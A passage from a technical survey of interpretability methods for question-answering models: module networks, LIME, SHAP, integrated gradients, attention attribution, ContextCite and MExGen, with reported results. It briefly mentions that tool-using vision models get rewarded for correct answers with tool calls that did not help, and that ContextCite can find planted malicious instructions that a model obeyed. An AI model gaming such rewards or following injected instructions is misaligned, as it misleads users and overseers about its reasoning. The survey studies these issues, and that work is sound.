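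Simply picking the largest number would give the training procedure no signal for adjusting `find`. The second module therefore computes how likely each number is to be the largest of three random draws. If $n_j$ is a number in the passage and $n_{j-1}$ the next smaller one, then

$$p(\text{largest} = n_j) = p(x \le n_j)^3 - p(x \le n_{j-1})^3$$

Suppose `find` gives each field goal a probability of one third. The probability for 39 is then $1 - (2/3)^3$, or about 0.70, compared with 0.26 for 38 and 0.04 for 31. If `find` also included the touchdown pass and gave each of the four events a probability of 0.25, the probability for 40 would be $1 - 0.75^3$, or about 0.58, and the program would answer 40. A reader could trace that mistake to `find`.

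Gupta and colleagues tested the system on about a quarter of DROP, choosing questions whose opening words suggested the modules could handle them. It scored 77.4 F1, compared with 76.5 for MTMSN, the best competing model, which doesn't show its intermediate steps. It did worse at counting (55.7 against 61.6). With an extra module for addition and subtraction, the system scored 65.4 on all of DROP's development questions, compared with 72.8 for MTMSN.

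Correct answers alone were not enough to train the modules. Gupta and colleagues used hand-written patterns to supply programs for 2,000 of the training questions and the expected module outputs for 1,000. They also trained the modules to look for numbers, dates and other details within ten words of the event concerned. The BERT version failed to train without this last addition.

They also noted that training can make the explanation less reliable. For a question about the shortest field goal, training checks only whether the model found the shortest one, so `find` may learn to ignore the others. If a question needs a step that no module provides, training pushes the existing modules to perform it, which makes them worse at their own steps. This is partly why they tested the model on only part of DROP.

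### Whether modules do what their names say

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how often this goes wrong. For 215 DROP questions, people marked the spans that each module should select. The researchers supplied the correct program, so that parser errors would not count, and scored each module's output as

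$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\Big(\sum_{j \in s_i} p_j\Big)$$

where $s_1$ to $s_N$ are the marked spans and $p_j$ is the probability that the module gives to token $j$. Lower scores are better. The next table applies this to `find` in the field-goal question, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| What `find` selects | 31 yards | 38 yards | 39 yards | Score | Probability of answering 39 |
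|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three field goals | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
| Almost only the longest | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 9.2 | over 0.99 |

Both versions answer correctly, but in the second one `find` has taken over the work of `find-max-num`. It can do this because BERT's vector for "field goal" may already contain information about the word "longest". The second version is also more certain of the right answer, so training on answers alone would favour it. (The score for three spans cannot go below 3.3, so it is useful for comparing models on the same questions but doesn't show directly how far a module is from perfect.)

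The results for DROP were:

| Version | Answer F1 | Module score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No programs in training, with `extract-answer` | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No programs in training, without `extract-answer` | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Some programs in training | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Some programs and some module outputs in training | 65.7 | 6.5 |

The `extract-answer` module picks the answer directly from BERT's vectors, as an ordinary question-answering model does. It helps with questions that the other modules can't express, but the model also uses it for questions that the other modules could have learned from. Removing it made the remaining modules more faithful but lowered F1 by 2.7 points. Giving the model expected outputs for some modules improved faithfulness without lowering accuracy.

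Another version, without modules for sorting and comparing, scored 8.4. The paper says removing them made faithfulness much worse. That is true compared with the 6.5 in the last row but not the 11.2 above it, and the paper doesn't make clear whether this version was trained with module outputs.

### The same test on images

Subramanian and colleagues also used NLVR2, a dataset in which a model is given two images and must classify a sentence about them as true or false. For "All the dogs are black", the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and compares the totals. In one example, the basic network correctly answered "false", but `find` had missed one of the dogs. It had also tested whether the dogs were black, which a later module called `filter` was supposed to do.

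Here each module gives a probability to every box that an object detector has drawn around a possible object. Experts drew the correct boxes for 536 examples, and F1 measures how well each module's choices match them. The detector's boxes are imperfect, so the highest possible F1 is 0.89.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Network without modules | 71.7 | |
| `count` also sees image features | 71.2 | 0.11 |
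| `count` adds up the probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| `count` adjusts for overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| As above, with other words hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| As above, with marked objects in earlier training instead | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| With both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The most accurate module network was also the least faithful. Its `count` module could use the image features to perform the tasks of `find` and `filter` itself. In one case, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, yet `count` returned the correct total of three.

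Adding the probabilities prevents this, because `count` then depends entirely on the earlier modules. But it causes new errors, since twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each would count as one object. The third design corrects for doubtful and overlapping boxes using fewer than 300 learned parameters, and still has no access to the image features.

Hiding the other words stops information from leaking between steps. Before this change, `find` selected no llamas in a picture of llamas, apparently because the sentence mentioned eating and the module was searching for llamas that were eating. Given only the word "llamas", it found them. The earlier training used a different set of images in which people had marked the objects.

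Strict matching accounts for part of the low scores. When the researchers stopped penalising boxes that partly overlapped a correct one, the best version's score rose to 0.62 and the worst version's to 0.25. Scores were also much higher for common objects than for rare ones. The average `find` score was 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins.

Models with more faithful modules did not always do better on new kinds of question. On images, the least faithful model tended to do best with programs that were longer than those in its training data or combined steps in new ways. On DROP, however, a model trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than" scored 32.3 F1 when trained without expected module outputs and 78.3 when trained with them. A `find` module that has learned to pick the longest field goal is little use when the question is about the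 shortest.

### The problem in later systems

Dividing a network into modules does not seem to be enough to make each module learn a separate job. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) reports that modular networks trained only on the final output specialise poorly, especially when the task involves more rules, and that networks whose modules specialised perfectly did better.

Similar gaps appear in recent models that answer questions about images by calling tools, for example to crop part of a picture. *CodeV* (2025) looked only at correct answers and found that the cropped images contained the object in the question for 57% of tool calls by the model DeepEyes and 43% of those by Pixel-Reasoner. *FaithEyes* (2026) partly attributes such gaps to training that rewards any correct answer accompanied by a tool call, whether or not the call helped. Tool outputs can still matter. In *ToolGate*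 (2026), most calls left the model's immediate answer unchanged, but when a model had the right answer and then received a wrong tool output, it switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases.

### What each design would need

A faithful QED model would have to compute the explanation before the answer. For a question $q$ and passage $c$, the 2020 paper writes its model in the opposite order, with the answer $a$ first and the explanation $e$ second:

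$$p(a \mid q, c)\; p(e \mid a, q, c)$$

One possible alternative is

$$p(e \mid q, c)\; p(a \mid e)$$

where the second network sees only "how many seats in X" and "X's official capacity is 107,601", without the rest of the passage. If the model failed to link "Its" to the stadium, the sentence would contain no X and could not support the answer. The network that builds the explanation could still work out the answer first and choose links to suit it, as a selector can. The model would also need some other way to handle the 23% of answerable questions that have no QED explanation, or decline to answer them.

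*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a test that would suit a model trained to output an explanation. The test is designed for language models that write a checklist or query before making a decision. The tester keeps the input the same, edits the checklist or query so that a different decision should follow, and checks whether the model changes its decision. For QED, the tester could edit the explanation to link the question to a different stadium and check whether the answer changes.

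In a module network, the answer already depends on the modules' outputs, except where a design such as `extract-answer` or the first version of `count` lets the network bypass them. Making each output match its module's name is harder than removing those shortcuts. Training modules on expected outputs helps, but someone has to supply those outputs. *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (2021) avoids some of that work by training on pairs of questions that share a step and encouraging the shared step to give the same output. For instance, "longest field goal" and "shortest field goal" both need `find` to select every field goal, so `find` can't satisfy both questions by selecting just one field goal.

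Designers can also replace a learned module with fixed arithmetic, which cannot learn to do another module's task. One version of `count`, for example, only adds up probabilities. `find` has to be learned because it must recognise things like dogs or field goals in unfamiliar input. Even in the most faithful image model, the F1 for `find` was only 0.52, against a possible 0.89.

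## Post-hoc techniques tested on reading-comprehension models

Most question-answering models have no alignment, rationale or program for a reader to inspect, so they can only be explained post-hoc. Some post-hoc techniques only compare the model's outputs for different inputs, while others also use the network's internal values.

### Removing parts of the input

Input perturbation, the simplest technique, removes one part of the input, such as a word or a sentence, runs the model again, and scores that part by how much the answer's probability drops.

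LIME removes many parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for text:

1. Make many copies of the text and delete a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of the original answer.
3. Give each word a weight, so that adding up the weights of the words in a copy comes as close as possible to the model's probability for that copy.
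4. Show the words with the largest weights.

Copies that resemble the original count for more in the third step. If $f(z)$ is the model's probability for copy $z$, $g(z)$ is the sum of the weights, and $\pi(z)$ measures how similar the copy is to the original, LIME minimises

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. One explanation gave a high weight to "Posting", a word from the message headers. It appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a pattern in the dataset that would be useless elsewhere, which could not be detected from its accuracy.

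LIME's sum of word weights fits badly when the effect of one word depends on which others are present, as it often does in reading comprehension. Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs can also give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats it as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

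SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) define the score of part $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all parts and $f(S)$ is the output expected when only the parts in $S$ are known. The bracket measures how much adding part $i$ changes the output. The fraction makes the sum an average over every order in which the parts could be added.

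Lundberg and Lee show that only these scores meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and a starting value. A missing part must score zero. And if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whichever other parts are present, that part's score must not fall.

Computing the average exactly takes too long for most texts, because even 20 words have over a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's third step gives the same scores if it uses particular weights for the copies. These weights favour copies that keep almost all or almost none of the words, whereas LIME's usual weights favour only those that keep almost all.

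An invented example shows how much the results of the three techniques can differ. Suppose two sentences in a passage each say that precipitation falls under gravity. A model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 if the input includes either sentence or both, and 0.1 if it includes neither.

| Technique | Score for each sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input perturbation | 0 | Removing one sentence leaves the other |
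| LIME | 0.54 | Best fit when copies count 1 (complete), 0.5 (one sentence missing) and 0.1 (both missing) |
| SHAP | 0.4 | Average of 0.8 when the sentence is added first and 0 when it is added second |

All three results are correct by their own definitions. Input perturbation is useful for finding out what happens if an editor deletes one sentence, but its scores could also mislead a reader into thinking the model used neither sentence.

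### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be close to zero even for an important word, because a model that is already almost certain of its answer hardly responds to tiny changes in the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by adding up gradients along a path from an uninformative input, called the baseline, to the real one:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

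Here $x$ is the real input, $x'$ is the baseline and $F$ is the probability of the answer. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to the real text. In practice, a program computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the way. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. For example, if the model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 for the real question and 0.2 for a blank one, the scores of the question's words total 0.7.

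The points along the path are mixtures of word vectors that don't correspond to any real text, so some researchers doubt the method's value for language. Different formulas can also divide the credit differently. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 and 0, and the input is 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, while SHAP's formula gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

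They relied on mathematical conditions because they could not find an experiment that distinguishes a bad explanation from a bad model. If a technique highlights an irrelevant word, the technique may have failed, or the model may have used that word.

### Finding words that a model ignores

One way to test attribution scores is to use them to predict a mistake and then check whether the model makes it. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) did this with integrated gradients for three question-answering models. The baseline was an empty question, with the image, table or passage unchanged.

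The first model answered questions about images. It correctly answered "very" when asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". The explanation gave most of the credit for this answer to a few words such as "how" and "bricks", and very little to "symmetrical". The model gave the same answer when asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking.

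When Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the visual question-answering model kept more than half of its original accuracy. With empty questions it kept 44.3% of that accuracy, because it could often guess the answer from the image.

They then wrote phrases that add nothing to a question but contain high-scoring words, such as "in not a lot of words". For comparison, they used phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me". In the table, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly with every phrase in the group.

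| Model | Original accuracy (%) | With high-scoring phrases (%) | With low-scoring phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 61.1 | 19.0 | 46.9 |
| Questions about tables | 33.5 | 3.3 | 27.1 |

Any added phrase does some harm, but phrases chosen using integrated gradients do much more. The integrated-gradients scores therefore contain information about both models.

The table model turns each question into a series of operations. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the word "gold" triggered the operation that takes the first row. The answer was right only because the order of the table put that nation first. The model's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on a set of tables that included changes to the row order.

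The third model answered SQuAD questions. Mudrakarta and colleagues looked at 1,000 cases in which Jia and Liang's addSent procedure had added a distractor to the passage. In one, the question was whom Kubiak replaced after Super Bowl XXIV, and the word "Super" had a low score. A distractor about "Champ Bowl XXV" changed the model's answer.

The researchers expected a distractor to fail to mislead the model more often if it lacked a noun or adjective that had a high score in the question. Such distractors failed 63% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. The researchers also repaired some failed distractors by putting the missing noun back. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", a sentence about the mayor of Bracco did not mislead the model, but one about the mayor of Melfi did. The paper gives only a handful of repaired examples, so it doesn't show how often the repair works.

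These models date from 2017 and 2018, and newer ones may not have the same faults. But the study shows that a post-hoc technique can find faults that test scores don't reveal, without anyone redesigning the model. It doesn't show that all the technique's own scores are right, since a developer looking for weaknesses can ignore any that don't lead to a real fault.

### The dispute over attention weights

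Attention weights are part of the model's own computation, but researchers disagree about whether they explain its answers. In the simpler networks that researchers studied first, an encoder produces a vector $h_t$ for each word $t$, and the model answers from the weighted average

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

where the attention weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. A word with a weight of 0.6 seems to supply 60% of what the model uses. However, $h_t$ may also contain information about the other words, as the vectors in Chen and Durrett's alignment system do.

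In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) first tested whether other techniques also rank the words with high attention weights as important. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows their results for question answering. CNN is a set of questions about news articles, and bAbI consists of short artificial stories with questions that require one, two or three facts to answer.

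| Dataset | Attention and gradients | Attention and removing words | Attention and gradients, simpler encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three facts | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

The simpler encoder in the last column processes each word separately, so a word's vector contains no information about its neighbours. Agreement is much better with this encoder, which suggests that attention weights are misleading mainly because encoders mix information between words.

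Gradients and word removal are themselves post-hoc measures, and Jain and Wallace warn against treating them as the truth. They also accept that irrelevant words may lower the correlations. But gradients and word removal generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, so irrelevant words are probably not the whole problem.

Their second test changed only the attention weights in the network. They shuffled the weights at random, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible, so highlighting either is misleading.

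Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the first test was convincing, but they objected to the second for two reasons. The network learned to compute its attention weights together with everything else, so it might never produce the weights inserted from outside. Several sets of weights can also lead to the same output, especially when the model reduces a review of about 179 words to a single number. In their view, attention offers one of several possible explanations, and finding another doesn't prove it false.

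They also pointed out that, in Jain and Wallace's own results, shuffling the weights had a considerable effect on the CNN questions, where the model has many possible answers. The second test therefore provides less evidence about question answering than about sorting texts into two classes.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their own experiments only on two-class tasks. In one, they gave fixed attention weights to a very simple model that saw each word separately. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this model too. On film reviews, its F1 was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with weights from a second network trained to give the same outputs using different attention. The original weights also did better than the second network's on two of the other three datasets, and nearly the same on the third.

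However, that second network supports Jain and Wallace, because it classified film reviews as well as the original did (0.905 F1) with very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what an explanation has to do. Attention weights can show which words tend to be informative, but they don't reliably show what would have changed the answer. DeYoung and colleagues' deletion tests on MultiRC, where attention did barely better than a random ordering, are consistent with this. Later researchers have tried to improve attention as an explanation, and *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several of their changes, such as making the weights sparser. It also cites others who ask why attention needs to be faithful when other ways of scoring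 words already exist.

### Attention compared with LIME and input perturbation

*Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text* (Sydorova, Poerner and Roth, 2019) compares a model's own attention with post-hoc techniques. The model fills in blanks, as in "Walt Disney himself was the original voice of ___", using facts from a database and sentences from the web. It compares these with the question three times, computing new attention weights for the facts each time. Each explanation ranks the facts by importance.

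Nobody had marked which facts the model used, so the researchers added fake ones. They took the facts for an unrelated question and replaced the names, which produced sentences like "eBay is the largest marketplace in the Disney." They checked that the model could not find the correct answer from the fake facts alone. If it answered correctly when given both real and fake facts, it had presumably used a real one, so a good explanation should rank a real fact first. The model answered 2,661 of the 9,309 test questions correctly under these conditions.

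| Technique | Real fact ranked first (%) |
|---|---|
| Input perturbation | 97 |
| LIME | 85 |
| Attention, third comparison | 80 |
| Attention, average of all three | 78 |
| Attention, first comparison | 69 |
| Random choice | 55 |

This is an easy test, because any real fact counts as a success, even one the model didn't use. LIME may also have been at a disadvantage, because it used 1,000 random samples for each question and some questions came with thousands of facts.

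In a second experiment, 25 students, researchers and IT professionals compared two versions of the model, with F1 scores of 40 and 23. They saw a question, an answer that both versions had given, and the five facts that one technique ranked highest for each version. They judged which list explained the answer better, without knowing which version each list came from. The technique scored 1 if they definitely preferred the better version's list, 0 if they definitely preferred the other, and something in between if they were less certain. They made 600 comparisons, 200 for each technique.

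| Technique | Preferred the better version's list (%) | Difficult to say (%) | Preferred the worse version's list (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input perturbation | 16.5 | 73.0 | 10.5 | 0.524 |
| LIME | 23.5 | 47.5 | 29.0 | 0.476 |
| Average attention | 19.5 | 31.0 | 49.5 | 0.386 |

The techniques ranked in the same order as in the first experiment, and attention did significantly worse than both LIME and input perturbation. The difference between those two could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

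Sydorova and colleagues conclude that input perturbation helped people identify the better version, but the evidence for this is weak. Its score is barely above the 0.5 that guessing would give, and people could not decide in almost three quarters of the comparisons. The two lists were identical in 120 of the 200 comparisons. With LIME, more people chose the better version, but more also chose the worse one.

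When the lists came from the model's built-in attention weights, people preferred the worse version's list about two and a half times as often as the better version's, so the weights were a misleading guide to quality.

### Scoring pairs of words

All the techniques described so far score single words or facts. Reading comprehension depends on comparing a question with a passage, and a list of important words doesn't show which ones the model compared. For the Super Bowl question in Chen and Durrett's example, a technique might highlight "Super Bowl 50", "Champ Bowl" and both dates, but a reader couldn't tell whether the model had matched the two names or had just looked for a date after the word "played".

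A technique that scores pairs could show a strong link between "what day" and "August 18, 1991" and a weak one between the names. The result would look much like an alignment, although the model was not built to produce one.

One way to score pairs uses the links between tokens that attention creates. BERT has many sets of attention weights, with several in each layer, so showing them all would help nobody. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) applies the idea of integrated gradients to these weights. If $A$ contains all the attention weights for input $D$, the score of each link is

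$$\mathrm{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(D, \alpha A)}{\partial A}\,d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The method raises all the attention weights from zero to their real values and measures how strongly the answer responds to each one along the way. Adding up the scores for the same two tokens across all layers gives one number per pair. This avoids a weakness of raw attention, because a link with a large weight still scores low if the answer doesn't depend on it.

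In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) point out a problem with changing every layer at once. The attention weights in a higher layer normally depend on the layers below, so forcing them all to change together can distort the scores. Their layer-wise version changes one layer at a time and lets the network compute the others as usual:

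$$\mathrm{Attr}(A_i) = A_i \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{/i}(D, \alpha A_i)}{\partial A_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $A_i$ contains the attention weights of layer $i$, and $F_{/i}$ is the model with only that layer's weights replaced.

Explaining an answer through pairs of tokens also has drawbacks. A question and passage with 160 tokens have 25,600 ordered pairs, far too many to read. Because BERT mixes information between tokens, a link between two positions doesn't necessarily mean that BERT compared the two words there.

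### Predicting the answer when the passage changes

Ye and colleagues tested whether such scores reveal how a model will behave when its input changes, which is a form of simulatability. Their test has three steps:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, for example that it compares two films before saying they are of the same kind.
2. Write counterfactuals, meaning realistic changes to the input that would show whether the hypothesis is true, and run the model on them.
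3. Predict the result of the second step using only the explanation of the original example.

In their main example, the question is whether two films are both documentaries. The passage describes each as a documentary, and the model correctly answers "yes". Integrated gradients give high scores to both occurrences of "documentary", so a reader would naturally conclude that the model checked each film's genre. The researchers then replaced one or both of the words with "romance".

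| First film | Second film | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| documentary | documentary | yes | yes |
| romance | documentary | no | yes |
| documentary | romance | no | yes |
| romance | romance | no | yes |

The model answered "yes" every time, so it was not comparing the films as the question requires. The layer-wise pair scores assigned little importance to links involving "documentary". They looked less sensible than the integrated gradients but predicted the model's behaviour better. The integrated gradients gave a plausible explanation that was not faithful to the model.

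Ye and colleagues turn an explanation into a prediction by adding up the scores of the words they plan to change. If a technique scores pairs, they add up the scores of every pair that includes one of those words. If the total is above a threshold, they predict that the answer will change. For example, using invented numbers, suppose integrated gradients give the two words scores of 0.30 and 0.25, and the threshold is 0.40. The total is 0.55, so they predict a change, which is wrong here. If the pair scores add up to 0.05 and the threshold for pairs is 0.20, they correctly predict no change.

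They used this test on three kinds of question, all answered by RoBERTa models:

- **Yes-or-no questions.** They wrote counterfactuals for 50 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require combining facts from two paragraphs. The documentary question is one of these.
- **Bridge questions.** These also come from HotpotQA and have a main part and a part that identifies someone or something. One asks which government position a certain woman held, and identifies her by a film role. The model may look for any government position and ignore the rest. For each of 50 questions, two of the researchers each wrote a sentence that answers only the main part, such as one about Hillary Clinton having been secretary of state. Here they predicted a change if the main part had a large share of the whole question's score.
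- **Adversarial SQuAD.** They used 276 questions that each had at least four of Jia and Liang's distractors, and predicted whether the model would resist them all. Their prediction depended on the scores of the names and numbers in the question, since a model that uses these should be harder to mislead.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The first row shows the result of always predicting the more common outcome, and the second shows the result of using the model's confidence in its original answer.

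| Basis for the prediction | Yes-or-no | Bridge | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| DiffMask | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
| Archipelago (pairs) | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Attention attribution (pairs) | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
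| Layer-wise attention attribution (pairs) | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

DiffMask learns which tokens it can hide without changing the answer. Archipelago scores a pair of tokens by hiding almost everything else, which often leaves text that makes no sense as a question and passage. That may explain why Archipelago does worse than LIME and SHAP even though it scores pairs.

### How much the results support

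The best explanations help predict what the model will do. On adversarial SQuAD, LIME and the two attention-based techniques predict the model's behaviour about 10 points better than its own confidence does, without running the model on any distractors.

The evidence that pairs work better than single words is weaker. The 12-point lead on yes-or-no questions amounts to six questions out of 50. On bridge questions the lead over SHAP is one question, and on adversarial SQuAD the lead over LIME is about six out of 276. Only one of the three pair techniques, the one Ye and colleagues designed, beats the best single-word technique on all three sets. The original version of attention attribution scored 66% on yes-or-no questions, below LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients.

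The test also doesn't use the main advantage of pairs, because it adds up all the pairs that involve certain words and ignores which words they were paired with. A reader who looked at individual pairs might learn more, but this experiment can't show that.

The percentages are probably also too high, because Ye and colleagues chose each technique's threshold to give the best accuracy on the same examples they used for the test. With 50 examples, a threshold chosen this way can make a useless score look informative by chance. The model's confidence reaches 64% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions, for example. The paper also reports AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen example where the answer changes gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one where it doesn't. For confidence, it is 49.8%, about the same as guessing.

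By that measure, the layer-wise technique still clearly leads on yes-or-no questions, scoring 87.9% compared with 75.2% for integrated gradients, the best of the single-word techniques. On adversarial SQuAD, it scores 72.1%, compared with 68.3% for both LIME and SHAP. The paper reports that both leads are statistically significant.

Even a good score is useful only to someone who knows which words to look at. The researchers chose the words for each kind of question after deciding what might go wrong. Some causes of a model's answer are not in the words. When Ye and colleagues changed the order of the paragraphs, the model often gave a different answer, probably because it had learned where answers tend to appear. None of these techniques could have revealed this dependence on paragraph order.

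### Built-in scores and post-hoc scores on the same test

None of these studies compares alignment scores like Chen and Durrett's with post-hoc scores for the same model and questions, and possibly no published experiment does. Sydorova and colleagues come closest, but the built-in scores they tested were attention weights, which don't add up to a total that decides the answer as alignment scores do.

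Chen and Durrett's results for adversarial SQuAD aren't comparable with those of Ye and colleagues either. Chen and Durrett judged whether an answer was likely to be right using the alignment for a passage that already contained a distractor. Ye and colleagues had to predict from the original passage whether adding a distractor would change the answer, which is harder.

Researchers could use the existing data to compare alignment scores directly with LIME. For each of the 276 questions, they could run Chen and Durrett's system on the original passage, record the alignment scores for the names, and use LIME to score the same names. They could then add the distractors and see which scores better predicted how the system's output changed. The alignment scores have an advantage because they determine which sentence the system chooses. But they might still predict less accurately, because BERT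 recomputes all of them when the passage changes, whereas LIME bases its scores on how the system responds to changes.

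## Attributions, citations and written reasoning in answers from large language models

Large language models often answer from several documents at once, and many systems have them add citations or an explanation. The model writes these the same way it writes the answer, so they don't necessarily reflect how it reached that answer.

### Finding the sentences that caused a statement

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the parts of the supplied text that caused a model to write a particular statement, rather than the parts that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, that sentence caused the statement but doesn't support it.

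Their method works like LIME, but it leaves out whole sources, usually sentences, and gives each a 50% chance of being removed from a copy of the text. It also gives every copy equal importance. Instead of predicting the probability $p$ that the model would write the original statement, it predicts the logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit. The weights that predict the logits best are the sources' scores. ContextCite finds them with a standard technique called LASSO, which minimises

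$$\sum_i \Big(g_i - b - \sum_j w_j v_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

Here $g_i$ is the logit for copy $i$, $v_{ij}$ is 1 if that copy contains source $j$, $w_j$ is the source's weight, and $b$ is the predicted logit with no sources. The $\lambda$ term pushes the weights of unimportant sources to exactly zero. Most statements depend on only a few sources, so the method needs few copies. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 copies were enough for a good fit.

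A small example shows how the scores come about. Suppose the question is when Super Bowl 50 took place, the model answers "February 7, 2016", and the text has three sentences:

- **A:** Super Bowl 50 was an American football game.
- **B:** The game was played on February 7, 2016.
- **C:** The stadium is in California.

With so few sentences we can try all eight combinations. The numbers are invented.

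| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only C | 0.12 | −2 |
| A, or A and C | 0.27 | −1 |
| B, or B and C | 0.88 | 2 |
| A and B, or all three | 0.95 | 3 |

Adding A always raises the logit by 1, adding B raises it by 4, and adding C changes nothing. The scores are therefore 1, 4 and 0, apart from a slight reduction caused by $\lambda$. The effects on the probability aren't additive, because adding A raises it by 0.15 without B but by only 0.07 with B.

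Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and a set of news summaries, using two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the highest-scoring sentences from the input and measured how far the probability of the generated statement fell. With 32 copies of the input, each with random sentences removed, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients and a measure of similarity between the sentence and the statement. Attention weights did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

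The scores can also help locate malicious instructions hidden in the text. When the researchers planted one and the model followed it, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time.

But like LIME, ContextCite fits badly when two sources contain the same information. In the earlier example, where either of two sentences about gravity was enough for the answer, a fit to all four combinations would give each sentence a score of 2.2. Those scores predict that removing one sentence lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.75, when the probability actually stays the same. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this by predicting the results for a few copies that weren't used in the fit.

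The scores can also differ from what a reader would list as supporting evidence. A sentence that fully supports the answer can score close to zero if the model would have given the same answer from memory. Some statements depend on the text only indirectly. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may have no high-scoring source because it follows from the first.

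### Does an explanation help predict the next answer?

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) introduced *MExGen*, which also changes parts of the input and measures the effect on the output, but can do so at several levels of detail. For example, it might score whole sentences first and then only the words in the most important sentence, which avoids testing every word in the passage.

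In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used MExGen with a version of SHAP to compare attributions with explanations that models write themselves. They made 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, with both questions in each pair about the same passage. Three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered both questions. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to the second question, once without an explanation and once with an explanation of the first answer.

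The table shows how many percentage points the explanation added to the share of answers that the judge predicted exactly.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MExGen's top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top word only | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| MExGen's evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
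| Reason the model wrote after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

A single word gives the judge almost no information, and a reason written after the answer helps only a little. The top sentence and the reasoning written before the answer seem far more useful, but there are several reasons to doubt that they show how the models work.

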